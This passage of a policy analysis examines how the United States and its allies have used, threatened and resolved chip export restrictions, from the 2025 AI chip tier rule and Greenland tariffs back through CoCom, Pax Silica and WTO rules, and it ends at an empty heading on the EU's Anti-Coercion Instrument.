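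For 2025 to 2027, every other country had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, then the usual chip for training AI models, scores about 15,800, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s.

Buyers had several ways around the cap, according to PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), a briefing from a Polish foreign-policy institute:

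- Purchases of up to 1,700 chips by a single buyer did not count towards it.
- A government could double its country's cap by signing a technology-security agreement with the United States.
- A company could apply for certification to buy about 320,000 chips outside the national cap.

Under a separate limit, a large cloud company from an exempt country could put no more than 25 percent of its computing capacity in capped countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them.

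Seventeen of the EU's 27 members fell outside the top tier. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), they were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO. Five other NATO members, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, were also outside the top tier, so the rule capped 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies.

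Officially, the top tier was for countries with strong export controls and policies close to Washington's. All EU members apply the same export-control regulation, but each enforces it separately, so American officials could have had reasons to trust some more than others. They did not share any such reasons with Poland. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, called the decision "irresponsible" and said the outgoing administration could not explain why Poland was in the second tier, according to a news report reposted by Froggyweb.

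### How Europe objected

The European Commission responded on the day of the announcement with *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's embassy asked Washington for an explanation, and the deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the foreign minister to act, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Gawkowski also raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance in Paris that February.

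Members of the European Parliament argued that the tiers would divide the EU's single market. The rule covered re-exports as well as direct sales, so a German company that moved its own chips from Munich to Prague might have needed American permission. Five of the nine supercomputers the EU had commissioned by then were in capped countries, and it planned three more there. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that Washington was treating NATO allies unequally.

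The practical harm would have been modest at first. PISM estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips and thought its cap of 50,000 would probably be enough to train an effective model. It expected the caps to cause problems later, when companies in capped countries would need far more computing power to compete with the leading developers.

The rule looks more like pressure to protect American technology from China than an attempt to win concessions on other issues. A government could double its cap by accepting American security terms, but there was no published route into the top tier, which made the rule a poor way to change what Poland or Portugal did.

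### Withdrawal and the rules of late 2026

The caps never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and shortly before that date the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). European governments, Nvidia and Microsoft had all objected. The administration wanted to sell more American chips, so it may have given the companies' objections more weight.

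The formal repeal took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that replaced most of the tier system on 19 November 2026. The new rule has no national caps, but it requires licences for chips going to countries in certain US risk groups and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear smuggling to China.

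| Buyer | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| German company, in Germany | No cap | No general licence requirement |
| Polish company, in Poland | Counts towards a national cap of about 50,000 chips | No general licence requirement |
| Singaporean company, in Singapore | Counts towards a national cap of about 50,000 chips | Licence required |
| American company, in Singapore | Could seek certification outside the cap | Exempt if it qualifies, though the exporter must report the sale |

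Cyprus may be an exception within the EU. In January 2025 it was in one of the risk groups because of a US arms embargo, and chips bound for Cyprus would need a licence if it is still in that group.

Partners can now buy chips more freely, but Washington has set a new condition on how they use them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A French data centre that rents that much capacity to a Chinese company could therefore lose its supply of new chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

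The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also kept its claim of authority over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. A future administration that wanted to bring back caps would have to write a new licence requirement, but it would not first need to extend US jurisdiction. It is also unclear whom partners should lobby, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

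### The digital-tax threat

On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports over a dispute unrelated to China's access to chips. He wrote on social media that he would raise tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless countries removed digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. The Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes* quotes the post at length.

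Trump did not name a government, as Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) noted. France, Italy, Spain and Britain all had digital services taxes, according to Value the Markets' *Trump vows retaliation against countries with digital rules targeting US tech*. Trump's administration also disliked two EU laws, one on the content of online platforms and one on digital monopolies. A Commission spokesperson answered the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate its own economy.

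This was an explicit attempt to coerce partners, with a demand and a penalty in the same sentence. Japan never went that far in 2019. But Trump set no deadline and did not say which chips he would restrict or for whom, so it is hard to tell how serious he was.

The threat does not appear to have led to chip restrictions on the countries with digital taxes. None of the four is among the five countries that the November 2026 rule added, and none was in the risk groups in January 2025. There is also no good evidence that the chip threat added to the pressure from tariffs. Canada had dropped its digital tax in June 2025, two months before the post, in the hope of a better trade deal, according to Euronews (2025). Britain had kept its 2 percent tax and still got a deal.

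Withholding AI chips would also hurt more slowly than withholding chip materials. A chip plant that runs out of photoresist stops within weeks, but a data centre that can't buy new processors can keep using its old ones. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher quoted by Science|Business, estimated that a European AI facility would be outdated within three years without upgrades. That is serious for a company trying to build a leading model, but a government could wait out a short dispute. Withholding chips would also reduce Nvidia's sales and undermine the administration's own policy of spreading American AI abroad.

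### Tariffs over Greenland

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on imports from eight European countries, to start on 1 February and last until the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. ECFR's *Keep ice cool* (2026) lists the countries as Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Britain. The rate would rise to 25 percent in June, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Greenland Threats Reopen Tariff Wounds in Europe* (2026).

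A year earlier, Washington had placed all eight in the top tier, for its most trusted chip partners. The tariff list included the Netherlands even though the United States relied on it to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Transport Topics reported that Trump presented the tariffs partly as punishment for the countries' sending small numbers of troops to Greenland and partly as leverage over Denmark.

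EU officials held an emergency meeting on 18 January. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that allows countermeasures against economic pressure, according to RegFollower (2026). The law firm Pillsbury thought the EU was more likely to revive the tariffs it had prepared and then paused during an earlier dispute, which covered up to €93 billion of American goods. Others, including German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, wanted a softer response.

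Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January that he would not take Greenland by force, but he was still threatening tariffs. Later that day he met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, who as Dutch prime minister had faced American pressure over ASML in 2019. Trump then announced the "framework of a future deal" on Greenland and dropped the tariffs planned for February.

Europe's preparations to retaliate may have influenced Trump, but he had other reasons to retreat. ECFR had noted a few days earlier that the Supreme Court might soon strike down many of his tariffs and that 92 percent of Americans opposed taking Greenland by force. The announcement did not settle the underlying dispute. In the spring, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* still referred to "recurring threats to invade a NATO ally" and argued that they made it harder to win domestic support for closer Dutch cooperation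 on export controls.

### Who proposed using ASML

Financial analysts suggested that Europe restrict chipmaking machines in reply. *7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically* (Edwards, 2026) collected ideas from several banks and research firms. Analysts at Macquarie proposed export taxes on European goods that American buyers would struggle to replace, "such as chipmaking equipment or specialized machinery". Edwards added that losing access to ASML would cause difficulties for many American technology companies.

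The official options in press reports were tariffs and the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Neither Macron's reported appeal nor ECFR's advice on where Europe's leverage lay mentioned lithography. Officials may still have discussed ASML in private, and the instrument is broad enough that a call to use it could include export restrictions. Hoos had raised the possibility of using ASML as leverage a year earlier, in response to the tier rule, and warned that doing so could "severely damage or destroy" the company.

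A Dutch export tax on ASML's machines would probably achieve little. Suppose a chipmaker is building a $20 billion plant in the United States and spends $2 billion of that on ASML's machines. A 20 percent tax would add $400 million, or 2 percent of the cost of the plant. The chipmaker would object but still pay, because no one else sells the most advanced machines. To exert real pressure, the Dutch government would have to stop or delay deliveries.

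### Why a lithography cut-off is hard to aim

The American companies that Europe would most want to hurt do not buy lithography machines. Nvidia designs chips and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. If the Netherlands stopped shipping the machines only to the United States, Nvidia would still get chips from Taiwan, and the first to suffer would be companies with American plants, including Intel and Micron but also TSMC and Samsung.

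To affect Nvidia quickly, the Netherlands would have to act against TSMC in Taiwan. That would harm a partner with no part in the Greenland dispute and reduce the supply of chips to everyone. European data centres use the same Nvidia processors as American ones, and both need memory from South Korea.

| Dutch measure | Who is hit first | Effect on US AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| No new machines for the United States | Intel, Micron, and TSMC's and Samsung's American plants | Small at first, because most of their chips come from Asia |
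| No new machines for Taiwan or South Korea either | TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix | Supply grows more slowly, as existing machines keep running |
| No servicing in any of these places | All of these chipmakers | Output falls as machines fail, and Europe runs short too |

The Netherlands could in theory let TSMC keep its ASML machines on condition that it stopped making chips for American customers, but TSMC could hardly agree, because American designers are among its most important customers. The United States can use the foreign direct product rule to control products made in Taiwan with American technology, while the Netherlands has no comparable rule for chips made on ASML machines.

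A shortage would be particularly costly now. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while the European Commission was preparing to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years. CSIS used those figures to warn against cutting off Chinese memory makers, but the case against cutting off Samsung and SK Hynix is stronger because they supply much more of the world's memory.

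Europe had recently seen such damage spread to companies and countries outside a dispute. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of older chips, and China retaliated against the company. According to CSIS, the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

Washington could also retaliate against ASML by withholding the light sources that Cymer makes in California. Even if it did not, a ban on sales to the United States would cost ASML about 16 percent of its revenue, judging by CSIS's figures for 2025. The Dutch government would have to impose that loss on a Dutch company to help Denmark.

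The Netherlands might still have some leverage with a narrower threat, to slow licensing for the plants that the Trump administration wants chipmakers to build in the United States. This could delay those plants without affecting production in Taiwan, and the Dutch government could reverse it quickly. But Europe could press American companies in other ways without risking its chip supply. ECFR recommended threatening the access of social media platforms such as Facebook and X to the European market. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics, whom Edwards cites, put American services exports to the EU at $295 billion in 2024. Restricting those services would still harm European users and businesses.

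ASML's value as a threat also depends on its sales to China. China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and that share is falling. If the MATCH Act cut the share further, ASML would rely more on customers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and the Dutch government would find it harder to risk a quarrel with those countries.

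## Settling disputes by consultation: from CoCom to Pax Silica

Governments have mostly settled their disputes over chips late and through improvised diplomacy. South Korea saved its intelligence pact with Japan six hours before it was due to lapse, and Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs after a meeting in Davos. Partners could instead agree in advance to warn one another of new restrictions, meet within a set time and follow a procedure if they still disagreed. The United States and its Cold War allies came closest to this in CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls for more than four decades.

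### CoCom's consensus rule

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was formed in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Governments joined by informal agreement rather than by treaty, sent officials to confidential meetings in Paris and carried out the decisions under their own laws, much as partners now do with joint controls on China.

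The members kept three common lists, which covered weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses. They had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, and to approve many individual sales. A government that wanted to let a company export a listed machine to the Soviet Union took the case to Paris, where any other member could block it. For less sensitive goods, a government could approve the sale itself and report it.

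The CoCom veto reassured companies as well as governments. A Dutch firm that gave up a Soviet order knew that a German competitor would not get permission to fill it. American toolmakers had no such assurance about their foreign competitors when Washington restricted their sales to China in October 2022.

CoCom depended on its members' continued consent. In the early 1950s the members restricted exports of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain failed to persuade the United States to end the difference, and in 1957 it announced that it would stop applying the stricter list. Nobody could make Britain comply, and most other members followed its example.

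CoCom members also faced American threats. The Battle Act of 1951 required the United States to end aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc, but presidents granted waivers rather than cut off allies. The law resembled the later MATCH Act, with the important difference that it let the president easily avoid imposing the penalty.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

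CoCom's hardest test was a dispute over equipment that was mostly not on its lists. In 1981 Western European companies signed contracts to help build a roughly 4,500-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Their governments wanted the energy and, in a recession, the jobs. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that the sales would earn Moscow hard currency.

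After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban affected the pipeline's compressor stations, which push the gas along. AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy had contracts for 125 gas turbines, all designed around rotors from the American company General Electric.

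The Europeans had a possible substitute in Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that could make the rotors under a licence from General Electric. On 18 June 1982 Reagan blocked this option by extending the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The order applied even to technology that European firms had bought years earlier and to contracts they had already signed. It rested on the same idea as today's foreign direct product rule.

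European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, with varying degrees of force:

- Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid four companies from obeying the American order.
- France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, which then shipped three compressors from Le Havre.
- Italy and West Germany insisted that their companies honour the contracts.
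- The European Community protested formally that the controls broke international law.

The Commerce Department responded by banning sales of American goods to the companies that shipped. It soon narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment, which reduced the harm to firms that also bought American parts for other work.

In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic sensors to a French buyer. The company had refused because the sensors were bound for the Soviet Union, but the court found that international law gave the United States no adequate basis for controlling the sale. ASML could face the same conflict between American and Dutch legal demands if the Netherlands let the MATCH Act's deadline pass. But ASML's machines use light sources from California, which a Dutch court could not obtain for it,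 so the company would have more reason than Sensor Nederland did to obey Washington.

### What ended the pipeline dispute

Reagan withdrew the controls on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom's controls and to coordinate the terms of their loans to Moscow. The French government immediately denied being party to any such agreement.

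None of the allies gave up the pipeline, which was delivering gas to Western Europe by 1984. The United States therefore dropped its main demand and got promises of joint work in return. It most likely did so because further enforcement would have meant punishing more companies in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany while it needed those governments' support for new NATO missiles. European governments could also point out that the administration was still selling American grain to the Soviet Union.

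American companies were losing business too. Caterpillar could no longer sell pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union, and its Japanese rival Komatsu took orders that Caterpillar might have won.

Secretary of State George Shultz, who took office in July, led the talks that produced the compromise. CoCom gave the negotiators something to bargain with, though it did not settle the dispute, since none of its rules stopped a member from imposing its own controls. Instead of abandoning a project they wanted, European governments could offer stricter treatment of goods with clear military value, which they already accepted in principle. CoCom's members partly fulfilled that promise in 1984, when they agreed on new controls for computers and telephone-switching equipment.

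Consultation did not prevent coercion in the pipeline dispute. The allies had discussed the pipeline before Reagan extended the controls in June 1982, including at a summit in Versailles two weeks earlier. The serious bargaining came after both sides had learned how damaging a confrontation would be.

The same approach might work less well for partners today. In 1982 Washington was trying to stop a single project, and some of the American parts for it had already reached Europe. A chip toolmaker needs American parts and software for as long as it stays in business. If the Dutch defied Washington, the dispute could therefore last much longer, and the Netherlands would be less likely to win by waiting.

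### Wassenaar: notice after the decision

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in Vienna in 1996 and now has 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia. They agree on common control lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and no member can veto another's exports.

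CoCom let a government stop rivals from making a sale it had refused to license, but Wassenaar members only promise to tell one another about certain decisions. If one country refuses a licence for a sensitive item and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second country is meant to report this within 60 days, and preferably within 30. The item may already have shipped by the time the first country learns of the sale.

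This difference, together with Russia's veto over new controls, helps explain why Washington later relied on bilateral pressure. The Netherlands breaks no Wassenaar rule if it licenses the export of a lithography machine that the United States would have refused to license.

Neither CoCom nor Wassenaar protected members from one another. CoCom dealt with sales to adversaries, and Wassenaar lets each member decide how to license exports to other members. Japan and South Korea both belonged to Wassenaar when Japan tightened its licensing of chip materials for South Korea in 2019, but membership gave South Korea no right to a hearing before the change took effect.

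### What Pax Silica's members promise

Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has a wider scope than either body. Its December 2025 founding declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, AI models, data centres and transport. The full text, available in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short and consists mostly of beliefs and intentions.

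| Subject | What the declaration provides |
|---|---|
| Access to technology | Members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" |
| Protecting technology | Members see the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective policies |
| Unfair trade practices | Members intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" |
| Notice before restricting exports to another member | Nothing |
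| Duty to consult | Nothing |
| Procedure for disputes | Nothing |

The promise of access comes closest to an assurance of supply, but it is weak. The word "endeavor" requires only an attempt, and the declaration does not define "trusted partner" or say that its members are trusted partners. A government that withheld chips from another signatory could argue that it had tried to provide access, or that it no longer trusted the other country.

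Observers doubted early on that Pax Silica would produce anything concrete in the near term, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Critics have also called it unfocused and too centred on the United States. Bean acknowledges this criticism in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but defends the initiative as the best-placed group of its kind.

A loose declaration like Pax Silica's can bring in governments that would never accept an American veto over their exports, and officials who meet regularly on minerals or ports may find it easier to raise a dispute over chips. But the declaration creates no common lists and no practice of members submitting real cases to one another. CoCom also had no treaty, but it had both of these, and they gave its informal promises force.

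### Whether dependence on a partner counts

American officials describe Pax Silica as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies", a phrase that could in principle cover Europe's dependence on American AI chips or South Korea's on American tools. The declaration that Australia published refers instead to "excessive dependencies". Japan's copy, which accompanies the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and the text from Seoul that The Korea Times (2025) quotes also use that wording.

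NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a different version, which includes the phrase "coercive dependencies" and aims some of its measures at "third countries" and "countries or entities of concern". None of these phrases appear in the governments' copies. NE Global's version might be an earlier American draft that partners softened, though nothing in it confirms this. Its references to third countries would have made clear that the members were worried about outsiders.

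The published wording can be read more broadly, because "excessive" describes how much a country relies on a supplier and makes no exception for friendly ones. A Dutch official could say in good faith that Europe's near-total reliance on American AI processors is excessive. But the published sentence also recommends "forging new connections with reliable partners" as the remedy, so as a whole it treats dependence on other members mainly as part of the solution.

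The initiative's American founder, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, seems to share this view. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* reports that Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States. The paper takes China to be the implied source of coercion.

So the declaration does not forbid members from reducing their dependence on the United States, but it does not help them do so. For a partner worried about American pressure, the advice to buy more from trusted suppliers could make the problem worse. A European data centre that replaced Chinese equipment with American equipment would face less risk from China but more from the United States.

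### Who has joined, and on what terms

Seven governments signed in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign, according to The Korea Times. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined between January and May 2026. In June, an American official announced nine new signatories, including the EU, the Netherlands and Germany, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Greece also joined that month, and Italy joined in July.

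ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026. A longer membership list adds Kazakhstan, Portugal and six Latin American countries to those named above, bringing the total to 27. The counts may differ because the declaration is easy to confuse with a separate statement on access to AI, which 35 countries signed.

Taiwan is the most important non-signatory, though it takes part. The other governments with authority over the main chokepoints, those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, are all members.

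Before joining Pax Silica, some European governments feared that Washington might use it to divide EU countries, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. France and others asked how much control national governments would keep. The Commission replied in a statement that the declaration was "not legally binding" and would not affect EU export controls or the EU's freedom to regulate. It also promised to consult the member states about future meetings.

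These terms protect Europe from obligations to the United States but give Europe no enforceable rights. The Commission tried to get an assurance on supply separately. It joined on the understanding that an EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips, and planned to ask Washington to confirm that it would impose no export restrictions.

In the 2025 statement, the EU announced plans to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States committed only to try to facilitate those exports once the requirements were in place. The European Commission's notice of 25 June, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), mentions closer coordination and new business opportunities but no confirmed guarantee of chips.

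### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out what they want to protect. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Their list of sensitive technologies includes materials, components, software and know-how, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which reproduces a report on the State Department's announcement. A second category covers infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications.

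The signatories also recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion and supply disruptions. As the announcement describes it, this is not limited to coercion by outsiders. But the definition of sensitive technologies includes the danger that "hostile actors" might acquire them, and the closing pledge describes the signatories as "aligned partners". If Japan or the United States held up South Korea's supplies, South Korea could quote the passage on coercion as a diplomatic argument, but no one would be obliged to respond.

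Five proposed working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience, might eventually provide a place to make that argument. But the declaration does not specify how members will carry out their commitments, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) points out. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the declaration creates no common control list or binding system of joint restrictions on China.

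According to the same account, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad. The Dutch government publicly rejected the MATCH Act the same month. It could support supply-chain cooperation and refuse an American deadline without contradicting itself, because Pax Silica does not specify how members should resolve a conflict between the two.

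### Early warnings and crisis meetings

Other agreements set out more clearly what governments should do in an emergency. The Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, which took effect in February 2024, has the most developed procedure. The United States negotiated it with 13 other countries, including Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. A member that faces or expects a serious shortage can call an emergency meeting of its Crisis Response Network, which is meant to convene within 15 days. The others then share information and look for ways to help, such as finding another supplier or speeding up a shipment.

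The network's members first chose South Korea as chair and Japan as vice-chair, which put the two sides of the 2019 dispute in charge of responding to shortages. Officials have practised with a simulated crisis, but no member is widely known to have called an emergency meeting over another member's export restrictions.

The leaders of Japan, South Korea and the United States agreed on a smaller arrangement at Camp David in August 2023, five months after Tokyo and Seoul settled most of their dispute. They would test an early-warning system in which officials and embassies would share signs of trouble in the supply of important goods, including minerals and batteries. The leaders hoped it would help them resist economic coercion. The announcement set no deadline for a reply and did not require a government to warn the others about its own restrictions.

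In a separate document from the same summit, the three leaders committed their governments to consult quickly about regional threats to their shared interests. The document expressly created no legal obligations. That spring, Japan and South Korea had also started a bilateral dialogue on economic security, run by their national security offices. The dialogue gives them a regular channel that would have been useful in 2019, although either government can decline to discuss a particular licence.

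In 2024 the United States and the EU reported that the early-warning system for chips they set up in 2022 had helped them monitor the gallium and germanium markets after China restricted exports of both metals. This was a sensible use of the system, but politically easy, since neither side had caused the problem.

Some newer declarations mention coercion directly. In June 2026 Japan and Britain promised to share information and consult on "instances of economic coercion", according to the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also declared that export controls should be narrow and non-discriminatory, a standard that would apply to their own controls too. Australia and Japan likewise committed in 2026 to consult on emergencies linked to coercion, geopolitical tension or major market disruption, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Japan expand cooperation on AI, supply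 chains and resilience*.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | What governments undertake to do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific Crisis Response Network | A member faces or expects a serious shortage and asks for a meeting | 15 days | Meet, share information and look for ways to help | Simulated crisis |
| Japan–South Korea–US early warning | Signs of a possible supply disruption | None announced | Share information | No public case |
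| US–EU early warning for chips | Signs of a possible chip supply disruption | None announced | Share information | Gallium and germanium |
| Japan–UK declaration | An instance of economic coercion | None in the coercion clause | Share information, consult and consider a response | No public case |
| Australia–Japan declaration | Coercion, geopolitical tension or major market disruption | None reported | Consult | No public case |
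| Pax Silica's founding declaration | None | None | No duty to consult | None |

Most of these arrangements assume that the members face a shortage together, and they work less well when one member causes it. The official asked to share information about a disruption may be the one delaying the licence, and would then have a strong reason to call the delay routine.

Suppose that in 2027 Japan began taking 90 days to review each shipment of EUV photoresist to a South Korean chip plant that held 60 days' stock. Pax Silica would give Seoul a contact in Tokyo and some language on coercion to cite. The trilateral early-warning system might alert Washington in the first week, and Washington could then get involved sooner than it did in 2019.

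The Indo-Pacific network would set the only fixed deadline. If South Korea asked for a meeting on the first day, Japanese officials would have to meet their counterparts by day 15, with 45 days of photoresist left. That is enough time for a supplier to send more under an emergency licence, or for Washington to press Tokyo. The meeting would also make it harder for Japan to stay silent. But Japan could still say, as it did in 2019, that the reviews protected its national security and that the details were confidential, and the network could not order it to issue the licences.

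## Rules that answer coercion: the WTO and the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels can rule that an export restriction is illegal, and since 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it retaliate against governments that put economic pressure on it. Both go further than a consultation procedure, which cannot make a government release a shipment. But both are slow, and American resistance has weakened the WTO.

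### The ban on export restrictions

The WTO's main agreement on goods, the GATT, bans most export restrictions. Under Article XI, a government may tax its exports but may not block or limit them through quotas, licences or other measures.

Slow licensing can break this rule too. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to police the prices of Japanese chips sold abroad, and the European Community complained. A GATT panel ruled in 1988 that Japan had illegally restricted exports, partly because officials took up to three months to license chips bound for countries other than the United States. In 2019 a Japanese official predicted that licensing chip materials for South Korea would take about as long, 90 days.

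Article XXI contains an exception for national security. A government may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or comes during a war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that only the government using the exception can judge whether it applies.

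The first WTO panel to rule on the security exception, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), held that a government decides what its security requires, but a panel decides whether one of the situations listed in the exception exists, such as an emergency in international relations. Russia won because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency, though ordinary political and economic disputes are not. In December 2022 other panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency that could justify them.

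Washington replied that it would not let the WTO decide what American security required, and in January 2023 it appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. An appeal that cannot be heard keeps a ruling from taking legal effect, so the winning side cannot get permission to retaliate.

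Some WTO members have agreed to use an interim appeals system among themselves. The EU helped found it in 2020 and Japan joined in March 2023, but the United States has not joined. A dispute between the Netherlands and Japan could therefore reach a binding decision, while the United States could block any ruling against it.

Article XI might also cover only part of the MATCH Act. If Washington stopped American parts from reaching ASML, it would be restricting its own exports, which the article clearly covers. No panel has decided whether the article also covers an American ban on shipping a Dutch machine from the Netherlands to China.

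### What South Korea's complaint achieved

South Korea first raised Japan's 2019 export curbs at the WTO's goods council, a week after they began. It objected that Japan had cited only "damage of trust" and no basis in WTO rules, according to BSS's *S. Korea airs concern over Japan’s curbs on exports of tech-related material* (2019). On 11 September it started a formal case by requesting consultations (WTO, *Japan – Measures Related to the Exportation of Products and Technology to Korea*, 2019).

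South Korea's three main claims were that individual licensing restricted exports, that Japan treated South Korea worse than other WTO members, and that Japan had applied its licensing rules unreasonably. Shiojiri notes in *Japan's Measures on Export Control to the Republic of Korea* that Japan maintained its measures followed international export-control guidelines. Following such guidelines does not in itself satisfy the GATT, so Japan would probably have needed the security exception.

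Under the 2019 panel's interpretation, a dispute over court rulings would hardly have qualified as an emergency. Japan might have had a stronger defense under the clause on military supplies, at least for hydrogen fluoride, but it would have needed evidence. The main benefit of a case for South Korea was that a panel could have asked Japan in confidence for the details METI had not published, and drawn its own conclusions if Japan refused.

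The claim of unequal treatment was riskier. Any government that keeps a list of trusted destinations treats some WTO members better than others, so a broad ruling against Japan's list could have threatened those of other governments. South Korea had its own list and removed Japan from it a week after filing the complaint.

The case moved slowly, mainly because South Korea used it as leverage. It paused the complaint in November 2019 as part of the deal that saved the intelligence pact, then revived it in June 2020 when Japan had not lifted the curbs. The WTO agreed on 29 July to set up a panel, more than ten months after South Korea requested consultations. At that meeting, the United States argued that only Japan could judge what its own security required. American officials were defending a principle they relied on themselves, but in effect they backed one ally's restrictions against another.

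The two sides never appointed the panellists, and South Korea withdrew the complaint as part of the settlement in March 2023. A ruling in its favour would have brought little relief. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so South Korean companies would have received nothing for past losses. Japan could also have appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, since it joined the interim appeal system only that month. The complaint did give Seoul something to trade with little harm to itself, whereas its threat to leave the intelligence pact had angered Washington.

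### Whether a Pacific trade agreement would help

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has a better dispute procedure than the WTO. A panel should issue its first report within 150 days of the last panellist's appointment and its final report 30 days later. There is no appeal, so the loser cannot stall the case as it can at the WTO.

But South Korea is not a member of the CPTPP, and the agreement's security exception would help Japan. The exception lets a government take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and it omits the GATT's list of situations in which such measures are allowed. A panel would therefore have much less to review. South Korea might get a faster ruling under the CPTPP, but probably a less favorable one.

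Japan and South Korea already share a more suitable agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which has applied between them since February 2022. It too bans most export restrictions and has dispute panels whose rulings cannot be appealed. Its security exception still applies only in listed situations, although the list adds national emergencies and the protection of critical infrastructure. If Japan repeated its 2019 export curbs, this would be South Korea's best legal forum. But a ruling would take most of a year, and a chip plant's stocks would run out long before then.

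### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

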